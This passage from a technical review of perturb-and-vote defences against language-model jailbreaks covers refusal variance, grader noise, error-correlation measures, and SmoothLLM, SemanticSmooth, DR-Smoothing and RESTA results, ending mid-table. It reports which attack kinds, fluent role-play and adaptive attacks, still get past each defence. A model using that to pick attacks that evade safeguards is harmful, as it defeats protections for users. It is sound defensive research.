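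Real failure rates also depart from the beta distribution. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that a single beta curve could not fit its results because they had two clusters, with some harmful requests succeeding on nearly every try and a long tail rarely succeeding. Biroli used a log-normal curve, which has fewer prompts with failure rates very close to zero. Both works concern how often an attacker who keeps trying will eventually succeed, which depends heavily on the prompts that almost never fail. The limit of a vote depends instead on the share of prompts with failure rates above the threshold, so a curve that predicts the results of retries well may still predict those of votes badly.

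A tester also rarely needs precise estimates of very small failure rates, because a majority vote almost eliminates failures that rare. Such estimates matter more for a model that answers without a vote. Angell and colleagues obtain them efficiently by sampling replies from a version of the model that they have altered to be less safe, then reweighting the results to match the original. Their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition and can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 replies, but it requires access to the model's weights.

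### How refusals vary with seed and temperature

Published measurements of refusals mostly use unaltered prompts, so they show how much a model's refusals vary before a defence edits the prompt. In Larsen's tests of four small models, between 5% and 12% of harmful prompts changed label across five random seeds at temperature 0, and between 13% and 24% did at temperature 1. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority label of the five replies 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

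At low temperature, most prompts have a failure rate p(x) close to zero or one, so responses to an unaltered prompt would vary too little for a vote to help much. A perturb-and-vote defence can still get variation from its edits. Whether that helps depends on whether the edits raise or lower p(x).

Intermediate failure rates were more common in some topics than others. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found 112 requests about copyrighted material. On average, these got full compliance 45.9% of the time, and for 89.3% of them the most common label covered fewer than 16 of the 20 runs. None of the 15 requests about self-harm was that unstable. A test set with many copyright requests would therefore have more prompts near the threshold than one about self-harm, and a different ρ, even with the same model. An operator can use ρ from a published benchmark only if the benchmark has a mix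 of prompts similar to the operator's own.

Temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical replies. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) found that only 12% to 58% of replies repeated exactly between runs, and that the refusal label changed in 1.0% to 4.3% of cases. This happens because servers process prompts in batches. A different batch changes the order in which numbers are added, which slightly changes the rounding. When two candidate words are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the reply then diverges.

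In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) ran about 90 safety prompts up to 100 times each on four models and reports that estimated failure rates settled after roughly 20 to 50 samples per prompt. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 made little difference to the failure rate for three of the models, but lowered it from about 8% to 3% for the fourth, GPT-OSS-20B.

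The definition of failure made a larger difference. At temperature 0, Gemma 3N gave harmful replies 5.4% of the time, and its failure rate rose to 19.5% when Broadwater also counted harmless replies that didn't refuse. The same change raised GPT-OSS-20B's rate only from 1.3% to 1.7%, but counting incoherent text as well raised it to 7.8%. Heavy edits to a prompt can make replies less coherent, so a tester who counts incoherent replies as failures may blame the perturbation for harm that didn't occur. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* doesn't settle how many of the extra successes under repeated sampling are real and how many are incoherent replies that got past the grader.

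### How refusals vary with wording

Rewording a request can change refusal rates much more than changing the seed. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) rewrote 116 requests for help with misconduct and compared eight models' responses to both versions. Asking whether the action was acceptable, instead of asking for help with it, raised the refusal rate from 52% to 88%. Stating the facts that the user wanted to conceal raised it from 49% to 65%, and stating the user's motive raised it from 55% to 63%. The models still recognised at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct. But asking whether something is acceptable calls for a different reply than asking for help with it, so these figures overstate the effect of a paraphrase that keeps the meaning.

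The paraphrases that Angell and colleagues tested stayed much closer to the original meaning. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the worst of 25 paraphrases raised Phi-4's chance of a harmful answer from about 5 in a trillion to 0.0015. This 300-million-fold increase makes almost no difference to a majority vote, because both probabilities are far below one half. In the six examples they give for three models, the highest probability after paraphrasing was 0.45. A majority vote would still refuse that prompt reliably, but only with many copies, because 0.45 is close to one half.

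False refusals can depend on wording just as strongly. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) tested language models on ordinary requests for recommendations, phrased in several ways. Across all phrasings, the models refused 31% of requests about doctors and 40% of those about nursing homes. They never refused one phrasing that asked for a list, but they refused two that asked for advice or about trust 64% to 84% of the time.

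If those rates hold for individual prompts, the outcome of the vote depends on the kind of perturbation. Light edits to a trust-based question would leave its phrasing intact, so a majority vote would nearly always result in a refusal. If a defence instead rephrased the question at random, using the same mix of phrasings, the model would refuse only 31% or 40% of the copies, and the vote would usually result in an answer.

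### Noise from the grader

Grader errors can affect the estimates in two ways. The grader inside the defence produces the votes, so its random errors are part of p(x). A test should therefore grade each reply exactly as the deployed system would. A second grader, outside the defence, checks whether the reply that reaches the user is harmful. Its errors are measurement noise, which a tester should try to reduce.

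Random grading errors make votes look more independent than the replies being graded. A grader that misses some harmful replies and wrongly flags some acceptable ones brings the measured failure rates of different prompts closer together. In the near-threshold set, where 30% of prompts have p(x) = 0.6, a grader that catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of acceptable ones lowers the measured correlation from 0.42 to 0.29. But the measured failure rate of the prompts at 0.6 only falls to 0.56, so they are still settled failures, and the lower correlation does not mean that voting works better.

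A grader can also make the same mistake on every reply to a prompt, for example because its list of refusal phrases omits the model's usual wording for that topic. Regrading the replies won't reveal these errors, which move p(x) toward zero or one and usually raise the correlation.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, measured both kinds of error while testing seven safeguards for language models. They gave the same grader the same reply twice at temperature 0, for 6,474 pairs. The score differed in 17.6% of the pairs and the final label in 4.7%. To reduce this noise, they graded each distinct reply five times, took the majority label, and applied it wherever the identical text occurred.

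Repeated grading could not fix the grader's systematic errors. One annotator, who could not see the grader's labels, checked 80 replies on which all five grades agreed, and disagreed with the grader on 17. The grader also refused to grade 240 of 8,003 replies, and a second grader judged 167 of those harmful. If Alotaibi and Ahmed had counted these refusals as safe, they would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 points for most of the safeguards.

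Different graders disagree more than one grader does with itself. Larsen's two graders gave the same label to 89.1% of replies. When he kept only the replies on which they agreed, the share of prompts with changing labels fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, though this filter also removes replies that really are borderline. A grader's consistency with itself also varies with the task. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had models judge general chatbot answers three times each, and the most reliable, Qwen 3, gave the same judgment all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

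### Measures of diversity on a two-by-two table

Researchers who combine classifiers have many other ways to measure shared errors, and *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles* (Kuncheva and Whitaker, 2003) compares ten of them. Several start from a table that sorts test cases by whether each of two voters is right. Suppose that on 100 harmful prompts, both voters refuse 65 times (A), only the first refuses 10 times (B), only the second refuses 10 times (C), and neither refuses 15 times (D). Each voter is right 75% of the time.

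| Measure | Definition | In this example | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q statistic | (AD − BC) / (AD + BC) | 0.81 | 0 |
| Correlation φ | (AD − BC) / √((A+B)(C+D)(A+C)(B+D)) | 0.47 | 0 |
| Disagreement | (B + C) / total | 0.20 | 0.375 |
| Double fault | D / total | 0.15 | 0.0625 |
| Interrater κ | 1 − disagreement / (2c(1 − c)), where c is average accuracy | 0.47 | 0 |
| Difficulty θ | variance, over prompts, of the share of voters that are right | 0.138 | 0.094 |

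Q and φ always have the same sign, but Q is often larger. Q reaches 1 as soon as B or C is empty, for example when one voter fails on every prompt that the other fails on, plus some others. φ reaches 1 only if the two voters fail on exactly the same prompts, which is impossible when their error rates differ. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) therefore divides φ by the highest value possible at the given error rates, which is 0.69 for rates of 10% and 5%. Copies that a defence draws in the same way have the same expected error rate, so they don't need this correction, but different models or safeguards usually do.

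For more than two voters, κ uses the disagreement averaged over all pairs, and θ uses the share of all the voters that are right. When the voters are copies of a prompt, κ equals the estimate of ρ from counting pairs, which is 0.62 in the worked example with 20 prompts. θ equals p̄(1 − p̄) divided by the effective number of votes, and it approaches the variance of p(x) as the number of copies grows. Kuncheva and Whitaker illustrate θ with seven classifiers that are each right 60% of the time. θ is 0.034 if their errors are independent, 0.240 if they all err on the same cases, and 0.004 if their errors overlap as little as possible.

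The accuracy of the vote can't be inferred from any of these measures. Kuncheva and Whitaker give an example with three classifiers, two always right and one always wrong, so the majority is always right. If one of the good classifiers becomes a copy of the bad one, the majority is always wrong, but two of the three pairs still disagree on every case, so measures based on disagreement don't change. Kuncheva and Whitaker's experiments led them to doubt that diversity measures are much use for building ensembles.

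Shipp and Kuncheva likewise found that only two of ten measures, double fault and difficulty, had a reasonable correlation with the accuracy of a majority vote. They expected this because both measures depend partly on how accurate the individual classifiers are. *A Diversity-Aware Model for Majority Vote Ensemble Accuracy* disputes the older finding that there is no clear link between diversity and accuracy. The two positions are compatible, because p̄ and ρ fix the whole distribution of difficulty, and therefore the accuracy of the vote, only when that distribution has a known shape, such as the beta.

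More disagreement among the votes can help or hurt, depending on whether the majority is right. Good diversity is the share of all votes that are wrong but overruled by a right majority, and bad diversity is the share that are right but overruled by a wrong one. The voted failure rate is exactly the single-copy failure rate minus good diversity plus bad diversity.

In the worked example, a vote over all ten copies overrules the failures on prompts with one or two failing copies, and these failures make up 2.5% of all copies. It also overrules the refusals on prompts with six or nine failing copies, and these refusals make up 4.5%. The failure rate therefore rises from 18% to 18 − 2.5 + 4.5 = 20%. A disagreement score would add the 2.5 and the 4.5, although the first lowers the failure rate and the second raises it.

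### Varying difficulty is enough to make failures coincide

Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1980s. For critical systems, they had separate teams write versions of the same program and took a vote among their outputs, hoping that the teams would make independent mistakes. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed how to analyse such systems when versions fail together. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes their key idea as recognising that some inputs are more difficult than others.

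In their model, each input has its own probability of making a randomly chosen program version fail. The algebra is the same as for ρ, with inputs in place of prompts and versions in place of copies. Failures that are independent for any given input are therefore correlated over all inputs. Suppose that teams write their versions without copying one another, and that 2% of inputs each make half of all versions fail while the rest cause no failures. A version then fails on 1% of inputs on average. If failures were independent over all inputs, two versions would fail together on 0.01% of them. The actual figure is 0.5%, fifty times as high.

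Eckhardt and Lee also derived a condition under which several versions do better than one. In their model, variation in difficulty is enough to produce correlated failures, so such failures are not evidence that two particular voters share a flaw.

### Separating difficulty from what two safeguards share

Alotaibi and Ahmed designed their study to make this distinction for different kinds of safeguard, including filters, a guard model, classifiers that read the target model's internal activations, and a perturb-and-vote defence. They took 100 harmful behaviours, such as a particular kind of fraud, from a public benchmark. For each behaviour, an automated attack then searched for a prompt that would get past each safeguard. They calculated the correlation φ between the lists of successes and failures for every pair of safeguards.

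Their main control was to run the attack on the target model, Vicuna-7B, with no safeguard. Three independent runs agreed with one another at φ = 0.658, 0.637 and 0.564, an average of 0.620. This agreement came from the behaviours and the attack, because some behaviours were easier to obtain than others.

Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, φ ranged from 0.488 to 0.646. These values are not clear evidence of substantial shared weaknesses, because no pair clearly exceeded the control. Only five pairs were above 0.620, by at most 0.026, while the three control runs spanned 0.094 and a typical pair's 95% interval was 0.343 wide. The six pairs with the guard model had correlations of 0.110 or less, but this does not prove diversity, because the guard model blocked nearly everything and had too few failures for a meaningful comparison.

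Grading one set of replies twice gave two lists that agreed at φ = 0.926, so noise in the grading accounted for only a small part of the gap between 0.620 and perfect agreement. Most of the gap came from randomness in the attack's search.

Behaviour difficulty explained most of the correlation between safeguards. Averaged over the 15 pairs, φ was 0.585. When Alotaibi and Ahmed held constant how often each behaviour succeeded against the unprotected model, it fell to 0.171, a reduction of 71%. They also fitted a model in which every behaviour has its own difficulty and every safeguard its own strength, with nothing else shared:

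log-odds of success = strength of the safeguard + difficulty of the behaviour.

This model predicts an average correlation of 0.487 from difficulty alone, which is 83% of the observed 0.585. The two percentages differ because the first is what remains after adjusting for observed success rates, while the second comes from fitted difficulties.

The share of the correlation that difficulty accounts for depends on the target and the attack. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, the attack succeeded on only about 15 of the 100 behaviours, and difficulty accounted for 34% of the correlation. The three control correlations were 0.504, 0.237 and 0.171, too far apart to serve as a baseline. After two runs, the control was 0.504 and no pair exceeded it, which looked clear until the third run overturned it. When failures are rare, a few behaviours can change φ a lot, so a tester needs more prompts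 and at least three runs. With a different attack on Vicuna, difficulty accounted for 48%, and again no pair clearly exceeded the control.

When the voters are independently drawn copies of one prompt, differences between prompts account for all of the error correlation ρ, so ρ does not need to be split into parts. A separate term for what two particular voters share is relevant only when the voters are of different kinds. The natural control is then the correlation between two copies of the same kind.

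### Failing on the same behaviour and failing on the same prompt

The correlations with a control of 0.620 measure whether safeguards fail on the same behaviours, not on the same prompts, because the attack wrote a new prompt for each safeguard. Suppose one prompt for a fraud request gets past a filter but not a guard model, and another for the same request gets past the guard model but not the filter. The safeguards look correlated because both failed on the behaviour, but used together they would have stopped both prompts.

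To measure failures on the same prompt, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave all seven safeguards the same 800 attack prompts. Correlations between pairs now ranged from 0.016 to 1.000. The perfect correlation was between a filter and an activation classifier. Neither had blocked any of the prompts, so both passed on the target model's own replies, and their results also correlated perfectly with those of the unprotected model. Scoring the unprotected model on the same prompts shows when two voters agree because neither blocks anything. Alotaibi and Ahmed treat an attack's success rate against the whole system as a separate quantity, which neither kind of correlation predicts.

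The ρ that an operator estimates from repeated copies measures how strongly copies of the same prompt tend to fail together. It applies to the prompts in the test set and others like them. An attacker who can reword a request can look for a version with p(x) above the voting threshold, so even if the model fails only occasionally on a behaviour in the test, there may be a wording on which it fails consistently.

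## Choosing how to perturb the prompt

Separate sampling already makes the votes independent, so perturbing the prompt helps by changing the failure rate p(x). On an attacked prompt, the perturbation has to bring p(x) below the voting threshold. It also has to keep p(x) low on plain harmful requests, which the model already refuses, and leave harmless requests clear enough for a good answer.

Suppose an attacked prompt gets a harmful answer 95% of the time when unedited. A perturbation that lowers this rate, p(x), to 0.6 helps if one copy decides, but a majority vote still usually fails, and adding copies makes failure more likely. If the perturbation lowers p(x) to 0.3, a nine-copy vote fails about 10% of the time.

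On plain harmful requests, voting can offset some of the damage from the edits. If the edits raise p(x) from 0.0002 to 0.1, a nine-copy vote fails 0.09% of the time. That is less than a hundredth of the failure rate for a single edited copy, but more than four times the rate for the unedited prompt, so the operator would be slightly safer on such a request with no defence.

### Why odd characters break and meaning survives

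An adversarial suffix depends on its exact characters, because the search that produced it kept a string that worked, and similar strings often don't. A language model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words, so changing one character can replace a token or split it in two. In the Llama 2 experiments of Robey and colleagues, the suffix made up 95 of the average prompt's 168 characters. A 10% swap redraws 16 characters of such a prompt. On average, about nine of them are in the suffix, and the suffix is untouched in fewer than one copy in a million.

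Fluent attacks, such as role-play and invented scenarios, work through the meaning of the whole prompt, which a few typos don't change. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) defines them partly by the absence of any short passage whose removal would stop the attack.

A typo's effect on a model's internal activations is also short-lived. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, compared the activations of three small open-weight models on prompts with and without typos. At the altered token, the activation vector turned by 43° to 56° on average. About ten tokens later, less than 15% of that effect remained.

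Edits that preserve a prompt's meaning also preserve fluent attacks, but edits heavy enough to destroy that meaning spoil harmless requests, which depend on their meaning too. A rewrite that loses only part of the meaning can avoid both problems. For instance, a summary may drop a fictional setting but keep the request inside it. The model then receives something close to the plain harmful request, which it usually refuses.

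### Character edits

SmoothLLM grew out of a 2023 experiment on how fragile adversarial suffixes are. Robey and colleagues took suffixes that succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2, and edited 5%, 10%, 15% or 20% of the characters in each suffix, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. At nearly every level, the success rate fell by at least half. At 10%, it fell below 1% for some kinds of edit, but the paper is inconsistent about which kinds, listing insertions and patches in the main text and swaps in a figure caption.

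They then tested the full defence, which edits the whole prompt, with two to ten copies and the same four edit rates. Editing 5% of the characters was enough to halve the attack's success rate on both models. With swaps and more than six copies, the rate fell below 1%.

In a later sweep on Vicuna, the success rate depended more on the share of text edited, q, than on the number of copies, N. The voting arithmetic predicts this, since q changes p(x) and N does not.

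Results on fluent attacks are weaker and less consistent. Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM halved the success rate of one such attack on Vicuna and GPT-4, and cut it by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. Two later papers report much smaller reductions for the same attack on GPT-3.5. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) measured a fall from 92% to 60%. In *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured a fall from 56% to 34%. The test conditions clearly differed, since even the undefended rates were far apart, so an operator shouldn't expect anything like a 29-fold reduction.

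Some attacks combine a suffix found by search with a hand-written template. Robey and colleagues report that one such attack had a near-zero success rate against SmoothLLM. A public benchmark also recorded a 0% success rate on Llama 2, but 68% on Vicuna. Character edits can break the suffix but leave the template readable, and the template alone may be enough to get past a model with weaker safety training.

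Lin and colleagues compared edits to characters with edits to whole words, using ten copies and a 10% edit rate:

| Edit | Suffix attack success | Fluent attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 98% |
| Swap characters | 3% | 72% |
| Insert characters | 6% | 78% |
| Patch of characters | 10% | 78% |
| Substitute words | 17% | 50% |
| Insert words | 23% | 60% |
| Delete words | 26% | 60% |

Character edits did better against the suffix attack, and word edits against the fluent attack. A word edit changes a passage's meaning more than a character edit does, but it leaves more of a suffix intact. An operator rarely knows which attack to expect, so Lin and colleagues choose the type of edit at random for each copy of the prompt.

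The position of the edits can also matter. In *AlcaTRAz*, Reš, Kaška and colleagues (2026) used an evolutionary search to learn where to insert punctuation in a prompt. Their defence makes one edited copy and takes no vote, so its results show the effect of perturbation alone. They tested it on 33 open-weight models with 22 kinds of attack, and a grader scored each reply from 0 (no help) to 10 (full compliance). The share of replies scoring 8 or more fell from 49.8% to 26.9%, and the share scoring 2 or less rose from 6.1% to 50.1%.

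These results cover many more models than the SmoothLLM experiments, but they don't show that learning the positions was necessary. Reš and colleagues didn't compare their rule with the same amount of randomly placed punctuation. They also trained and tested the rule with the same grader, so it may be fitted to that grader's quirks. Because the rule makes the same edits every time, responses to extra copies of a prompt would differ only through the model's random sampling.

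### Deleting words, or masking and refilling them

Random deletion removes part of the prompt without adding noise. Reš and colleagues included one such defence, RA-LLM, which drops random tokens. It improved the average score from 6.65 to 5.52 and raised the share of replies scoring 2 or less from 6.1% to 40.2%. But the fullest harmful answers, those scoring 8 or more, remained about as common, at 52.7% of replies compared with 49.8% without a defence.

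Self-denoised smoothing hides a random share of the tokens behind a mask symbol, asks the language model to fill the gaps, and votes over the same model's answers to several refilled copies. The method comes from text classification, where the aim was to keep a label stable when an attacker replaced a few words. Pratap and colleagues explain that the model is told to fill in each gap word by word if the masking rate is below a certain threshold. At higher rates it is told to remove the masks instead, which makes the method a form of random deletion.

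Refilling can destroy a strange suffix, because a model prompted for fluent text is unlikely to reproduce the original characters. It protects much less against a fluent attack. If 30% of a role-play prompt is masked, the remaining 70% contains most of the information needed to restore the rest, including the framing that made the attack work.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

Ji and colleagues' defence, SemanticSmooth, has a language model rewrite each copy of the prompt. The seven possible rewrites are correcting the spelling, putting the verbs in the past tense, substituting synonyms, translating into French, summarising, paraphrasing, and reformatting as a structured document. The model has to sample randomly, or every paraphrase of a prompt would be the same.

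Ji and colleagues tested the rewrites on Vicuna-13B with 50 harmful requests. The fixed attacks in this table are prompts prepared against the undefended model, while the adaptive attack was run directly against the defended one. Instruction accuracy is the share of explicit constraints in harmless prompts that the model's replies satisfied.

| Perturbation | Suffix attack, fixed | Fluent attack, fixed | Fluent attack, adaptive | Instruction accuracy |
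|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 76% | 46.8% |
| Character swaps | 0% | 46% | 48% | 18.7% |
| Spelling correction | 14% | 52% | 68% | 42.9% |
| Paraphrase | 12% | 40% | 64% | 40.7% |
| Translation | 8% | 46% | 72% | 30.1% |
| Summary | 4% | 28% | 38% | 29.1% |
| Learned choice of rewrite | 2% | 20% | 34% | 44.2% |

Among the single rewrites, summarising stopped the most attacks, but it also lost many of the details that harmless users had asked for. Spelling correction hardly changes a well-written prompt, so it kept answers accurate but did little against the adaptive fluent attack. Translation reduced the adaptive attack's success only from 76% to 72% and lowered instruction accuracy by almost 17 points.

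Learning which rewrites to use is meant to combine the benefits of strong and light ones. A small network reads the prompt and assigns a probability to each of the seven rewrites, and the defence uses these probabilities to draw a rewrite for each copy. During training, the network received a reward when the model refused an attacked prompt or answered a harmless one correctly. It learned to favour summaries and reformatting for attacked prompts, and spelling and tense changes for harmless ones.

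When a defence mixes rewrites, p(x) is a weighted average of the failure rates under each one, so choosing rewrites with lower failure rates more often reduces it. Suppose an attacked prompt fails on 20% of its summaries and 60% of its copies under each of the other six rewrites. Choosing uniformly among the seven rewrites gives p(x) = 0.54, and a nine-copy vote fails 60% of the time. If the network chooses a summary 70% of the time, p(x) falls to 0.32 and the vote fails 13% of the time.

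The network had seen examples of both attacks in the table during training. Another fluent attack, absent from the training data, succeeded on 26% of 50 requests with the network and 28% with always summarising, a difference of one request. The network's advantage in answer quality was much larger and persisted on a second set of harmless prompts that it hadn't trained on.

Paraphrasing a prompt can also make a strange suffix readable. Ji and colleagues had Vicuna-13B paraphrase 100 prompts with noise-like suffixes. The model left out the suffix in 17 cases and turned it into an understandable instruction, for example about tone or output format, in the other 83. People shown a reply and two paraphrases picked the matching paraphrase 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. So some suffixes appear to carry meaning for the model, and a paraphrase can preserve that meaning even though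 it changes every character.

Ji, Hou and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art robustness in their 2024 preprint. In the peer-reviewed version, published in December 2025, they called the robustness strong and also reported tests on manually written attacks.

### Disrupting the prompt, then repairing it

DR-Smoothing, which Lin and colleagues introduced in May 2026, makes random character or word edits to each copy of the prompt, then repairs the copy with one of SemanticSmooth's seven rewrites. The user gets one of the refusals if most replies to the repaired copies are refusals, and a reply to the original prompt if most are answers.

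The repair step is useful because raw edits produce garbled prompts. These look unlike most of the text in a model's training data, so the model's replies to them are hard to predict. The repair could restore the attack, but Lin and colleagues argue that this is unlikely, because the edits damage a few words while the rewrite is based on the meaning of the whole prompt. Their argument is more convincing for a suffix attack than for a fluent one, because the rewrite is meant to preserve the prompt's meaning, and a fluent attack is part of that meaning.

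They compared the defences on four models. These are the results for Vicuna-7B:

| Defence | Suffix attack | Fluent attack | Second fluent attack | Fluent attack, adaptive | Instruction accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 98% | 80% | – | 38.1% |
| SmoothLLM | 8.6% | 52% | 52% | 60% | 19.8% |
| SemanticSmooth, uniform choice | 7.4% | 42% | 56% | 48% | 25.2% |
| SemanticSmooth, learned choice | 2.2% | 22% | 44% | 28% | 35.4% |
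| DR-Smoothing, uniform choice | 3.4% | 36% | 51% | 40% | 30.5% |
| DR-Smoothing, learned choice | 0% | 20% | 38% | 22% | 36.7% |
| Erase-and-Check | 0% | 6% | 37% | 12% | 19.3% |

Erase-and-Check deletes parts of the prompt, runs a safety filter on each remainder, and refuses if the filter flags any of them, rather than taking a majority vote. It stopped more of the fluent attacks than DR-Smoothing did, but roughly halved instruction accuracy.

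Most of the improvement on the first fluent attack came from learning which rewrite to use. With SemanticSmooth, replacing a uniform choice with a learned one cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 22%. Adding random edits before the learned rewrite lowered it only slightly further, to 20%. A separate test of the repair step used only the suffix attack. Removing the repair raised that attack's success rate from 0% to 7.2% on Vicuna and from 1.0% to 10.3% on Qwen2.5.

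Lin and colleagues suggest that the repair helps because it moves the prompt further from the original, so the defence needs fewer random edits. Their plot of prompt representations doesn't support this well, because the prompts that the defence stopped had moved less than those that got through. The benefit may depend more on what the rewrite removes than on how much it changes the prompt.

On Qwen2.5-7B, the newest of the four models, SmoothLLM lowered the suffix attack's success rate only from 19.4% to 12.0%, while instruction accuracy fell from 61.6% to 31.3%. DR-Smoothing with a learned choice lowered the success rate to 1.0% and kept accuracy at 58.0%. The second fluent attack still succeeded 38% of the time against this defence, down from 60%. The other two models were Llama 2 and GPT-3.5. All four are at least two years old, so the ranking of the defences is more informative than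 the absolute rates.

The adaptive test probably understates the risk, because the attack rerun against each defended model was a general fluent one, not one designed around the defence's edits. Robey and colleagues likewise found that suffixes optimised against an approximation of SmoothLLM were no stronger than ordinary ones. But Reš and colleagues cite later adaptive attacks with success rates mostly above 95% against SmoothLLM.

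### Adding noise inside the model

An operator who runs the model directly can perturb its internal representation of the prompt instead of the text. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2024) describes RESTA, a defence that adds random noise to the embeddings of the user's text. In one version, the noise changes each embedding's length but keeps its direction, which may hold much of the token's meaning.

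RESTA also votes differently. It makes ten noisy versions of the prompt, and the model uses each one to predict the next token of a single shared reply. RESTA adds the most common prediction to the reply, then repeats the vote with the same ten versions until the reply has 20 tokens. The model finishes the reply from the clean prompt. The idea is that the opening of a reply usually determines whether the rest will be a refusal or an answer.

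The binomial formula for refusal votes doesn't apply to this procedure, because the versions vote on tokens and share the reply so far. Refusal can even lose when most versions would refuse, because they may start their refusals with different tokens. If three versions propose "I", three propose "Sorry" and four propose "Sure", the reply will begin with "Sure".

On Vicuna-13B, one RESTA noise setting reduced a suffix attack's success rate from 94% to 2% and a fluent attack's from 84% to 30%. SmoothLLM reduced them to 7% and 66%. On harmless prompts, a grader preferred the model's replies to reference replies 61.5% of the time without a defence, 50.3% with RESTA and 27.8% with SmoothLLM. The two defences were closer on strict instructions, where accuracy fell from 47% to 27.5% with RESTA and 24% with SmoothLLM.

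Lighter noise kept instruction accuracy higher, at 44.4%, but the fluent attack still succeeded 50% of the time. Against an attack that combines a template with a suffix, RESTA reduced the success rate from 96% to 44%. Hase and colleagues chose the type and strength of noise separately for each attack, whereas an operator would have to choose one setting for all of them. They tested only fixed attack prompts on Vicuna and Llama 2.

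### When a perturbation weakens a refusal

Edits can also turn a refusal into an answer. David and colleagues tested this with ordinary typing errors on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-4-E4B, using 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. The light version made about three edits per prompt. The heavy version put a typo in every second word, or roughly 8% of the characters in typical English text, close to SmoothLLM's usual 10%.

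Across 294 comparisons on harmful prompts, 15 refusals became answers, mostly with heavy typos, and 12 answers became refusals. The paper also reports rates of 8% to 20% per model for heavy typos. These imply about 22 changes, more than the 15 refusals that became answers, so they probably count changes in both directions. Each model gave one reply to each version, always choosing its most likely next word. The test therefore shows that the most likely reply changed, but not how far p(x) moved or whether a vote would have reversed the change.

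Meaning-preserving rewrites carry the same risk. In an adaptive test by Ji and colleagues on Llama 2, translating the copies raised the success of one fluent attack from 36% to 40%, a difference of two prompts. Reš and colleagues also saw rare cases in which the undefended model refused and the defended one didn't. The largest increase was in the audit by Pratap and colleagues, where SmoothLLM raised the success of fluent attacks on Phi-4 from 24% to 38%. An operator should therefore measure p(x) on plain harmful requests with and without the perturbation, because a test set of only successful attacks contains no refusals for the defence to break.

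### What the edits cost in answer quality

Harmless users tend to get less accurate replies when the defence returns a reply to an edited copy of their prompt. Robey and colleagues found that instruction accuracy fell roughly linearly as they edited more characters. Even with 5% of the characters edited and 20 copies, accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning dropped from 76.7% to 70.3% for Llama 2 and from 77.4% to 71.9% for Vicuna. Using more copies doesn't prevent this loss, because the user still receives a reply to one edited prompt.

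How much perturbation lowers the quality of replies depends on the task. Instruction tests check exact constraints, such as writing only in lowercase, which a small edit to the prompt can obscure. Reš and colleagues used short factual questions, and average scores for replies fell only from 8.62 to 8.35 with learned punctuation and to 8.28 with random deletion. In the typing-error test, replies to harmless prompts kept the same substance in 82% to 96% of cases with light typos, but only 50% to 74% with heavy ones. An operator whose users submit code or detailed instructions needs to test on those, since short questions would understate the loss in quality.

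A defence can avoid most of this loss of accuracy by using the edited copies only for the vote and answering from the original prompt. Robey and colleagues tried a version of this and report that instruction accuracy matched the undefended model at every edit rate, with similar protection against attacks. As they describe the rule, however, the defence returns a reply to the original prompt when the vote does not favour a jailbreak. With a grader that looks for refusal phrases, the model would then receive an attacked prompt unedited just after refusing the edited copies. The safe order is to answer the original prompt only after the vote favours answering, as DR-Smoothing does.

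When the model answers from the original prompt, the main remaining drawback is false refusals. DR-Smoothing's instruction accuracy on Vicuna still fell from 38.1% to 30.5% with a uniform choice of rewrite. If the experiments followed the published procedure, the vote must have refused about a fifth of the instructions that the undefended model handled correctly. With a learned choice, accuracy fell only to 36.7%. Answering from the original prompt also helps attackers. If a harmful prompt passes the vote, the model answers it without any perturbation, so the harmful reply is as good as the undefended model's.

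## Choosing the voting rule and the number of copies

After choosing a perturbation, an operator must decide how many copies of the prompt to draw and how many of them the model must refuse before the system refuses the user. Requiring fewer refusals lets fewer harmful answers through but causes more false refusals. Extra copies can reduce both kinds of error, but only on prompts where the model refuses some copies and answers others.

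### From a veto to a unanimous refusal

Suppose a defence draws five copies of each prompt. On average, the model answers 30% of the copies of harmful prompts and refuses 15% of the copies of harmless ones. The strictest rule refuses a prompt if the model refuses any copy, the majority rule if it refuses at least three, and the most lenient rule only if it refuses all five. SmoothLLM answers only if the share of copies answered exceeds its margin γ, so with five copies a γ of 4/5 gives the strictest rule, 1/2 the majority rule, and 0 the most lenient.

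If every harmful prompt has p(x) = 0.3, the veto fails only when all five copies get an answer, which has probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A harmless prompt passes the veto only if no copy gets a refusal. That has probability 0.85⁵, or 44%, so the veto refuses 56% of harmless prompts.

In the "equal rates" columns below, this assumption holds for every prompt. The "mixed rates" columns have the same average error rates, but some of the errors are concentrated in certain prompts. In these columns, the model answers every copy of 20% of the harmful prompts and one in eight copies of the rest. It refuses every copy of 10% of the harmless prompts and one in 18 copies of the rest.

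| Refusals needed | Harmful answers, equal rates | False refusals, equal rates | Harmful answers, mixed rates | False refusals, mixed rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
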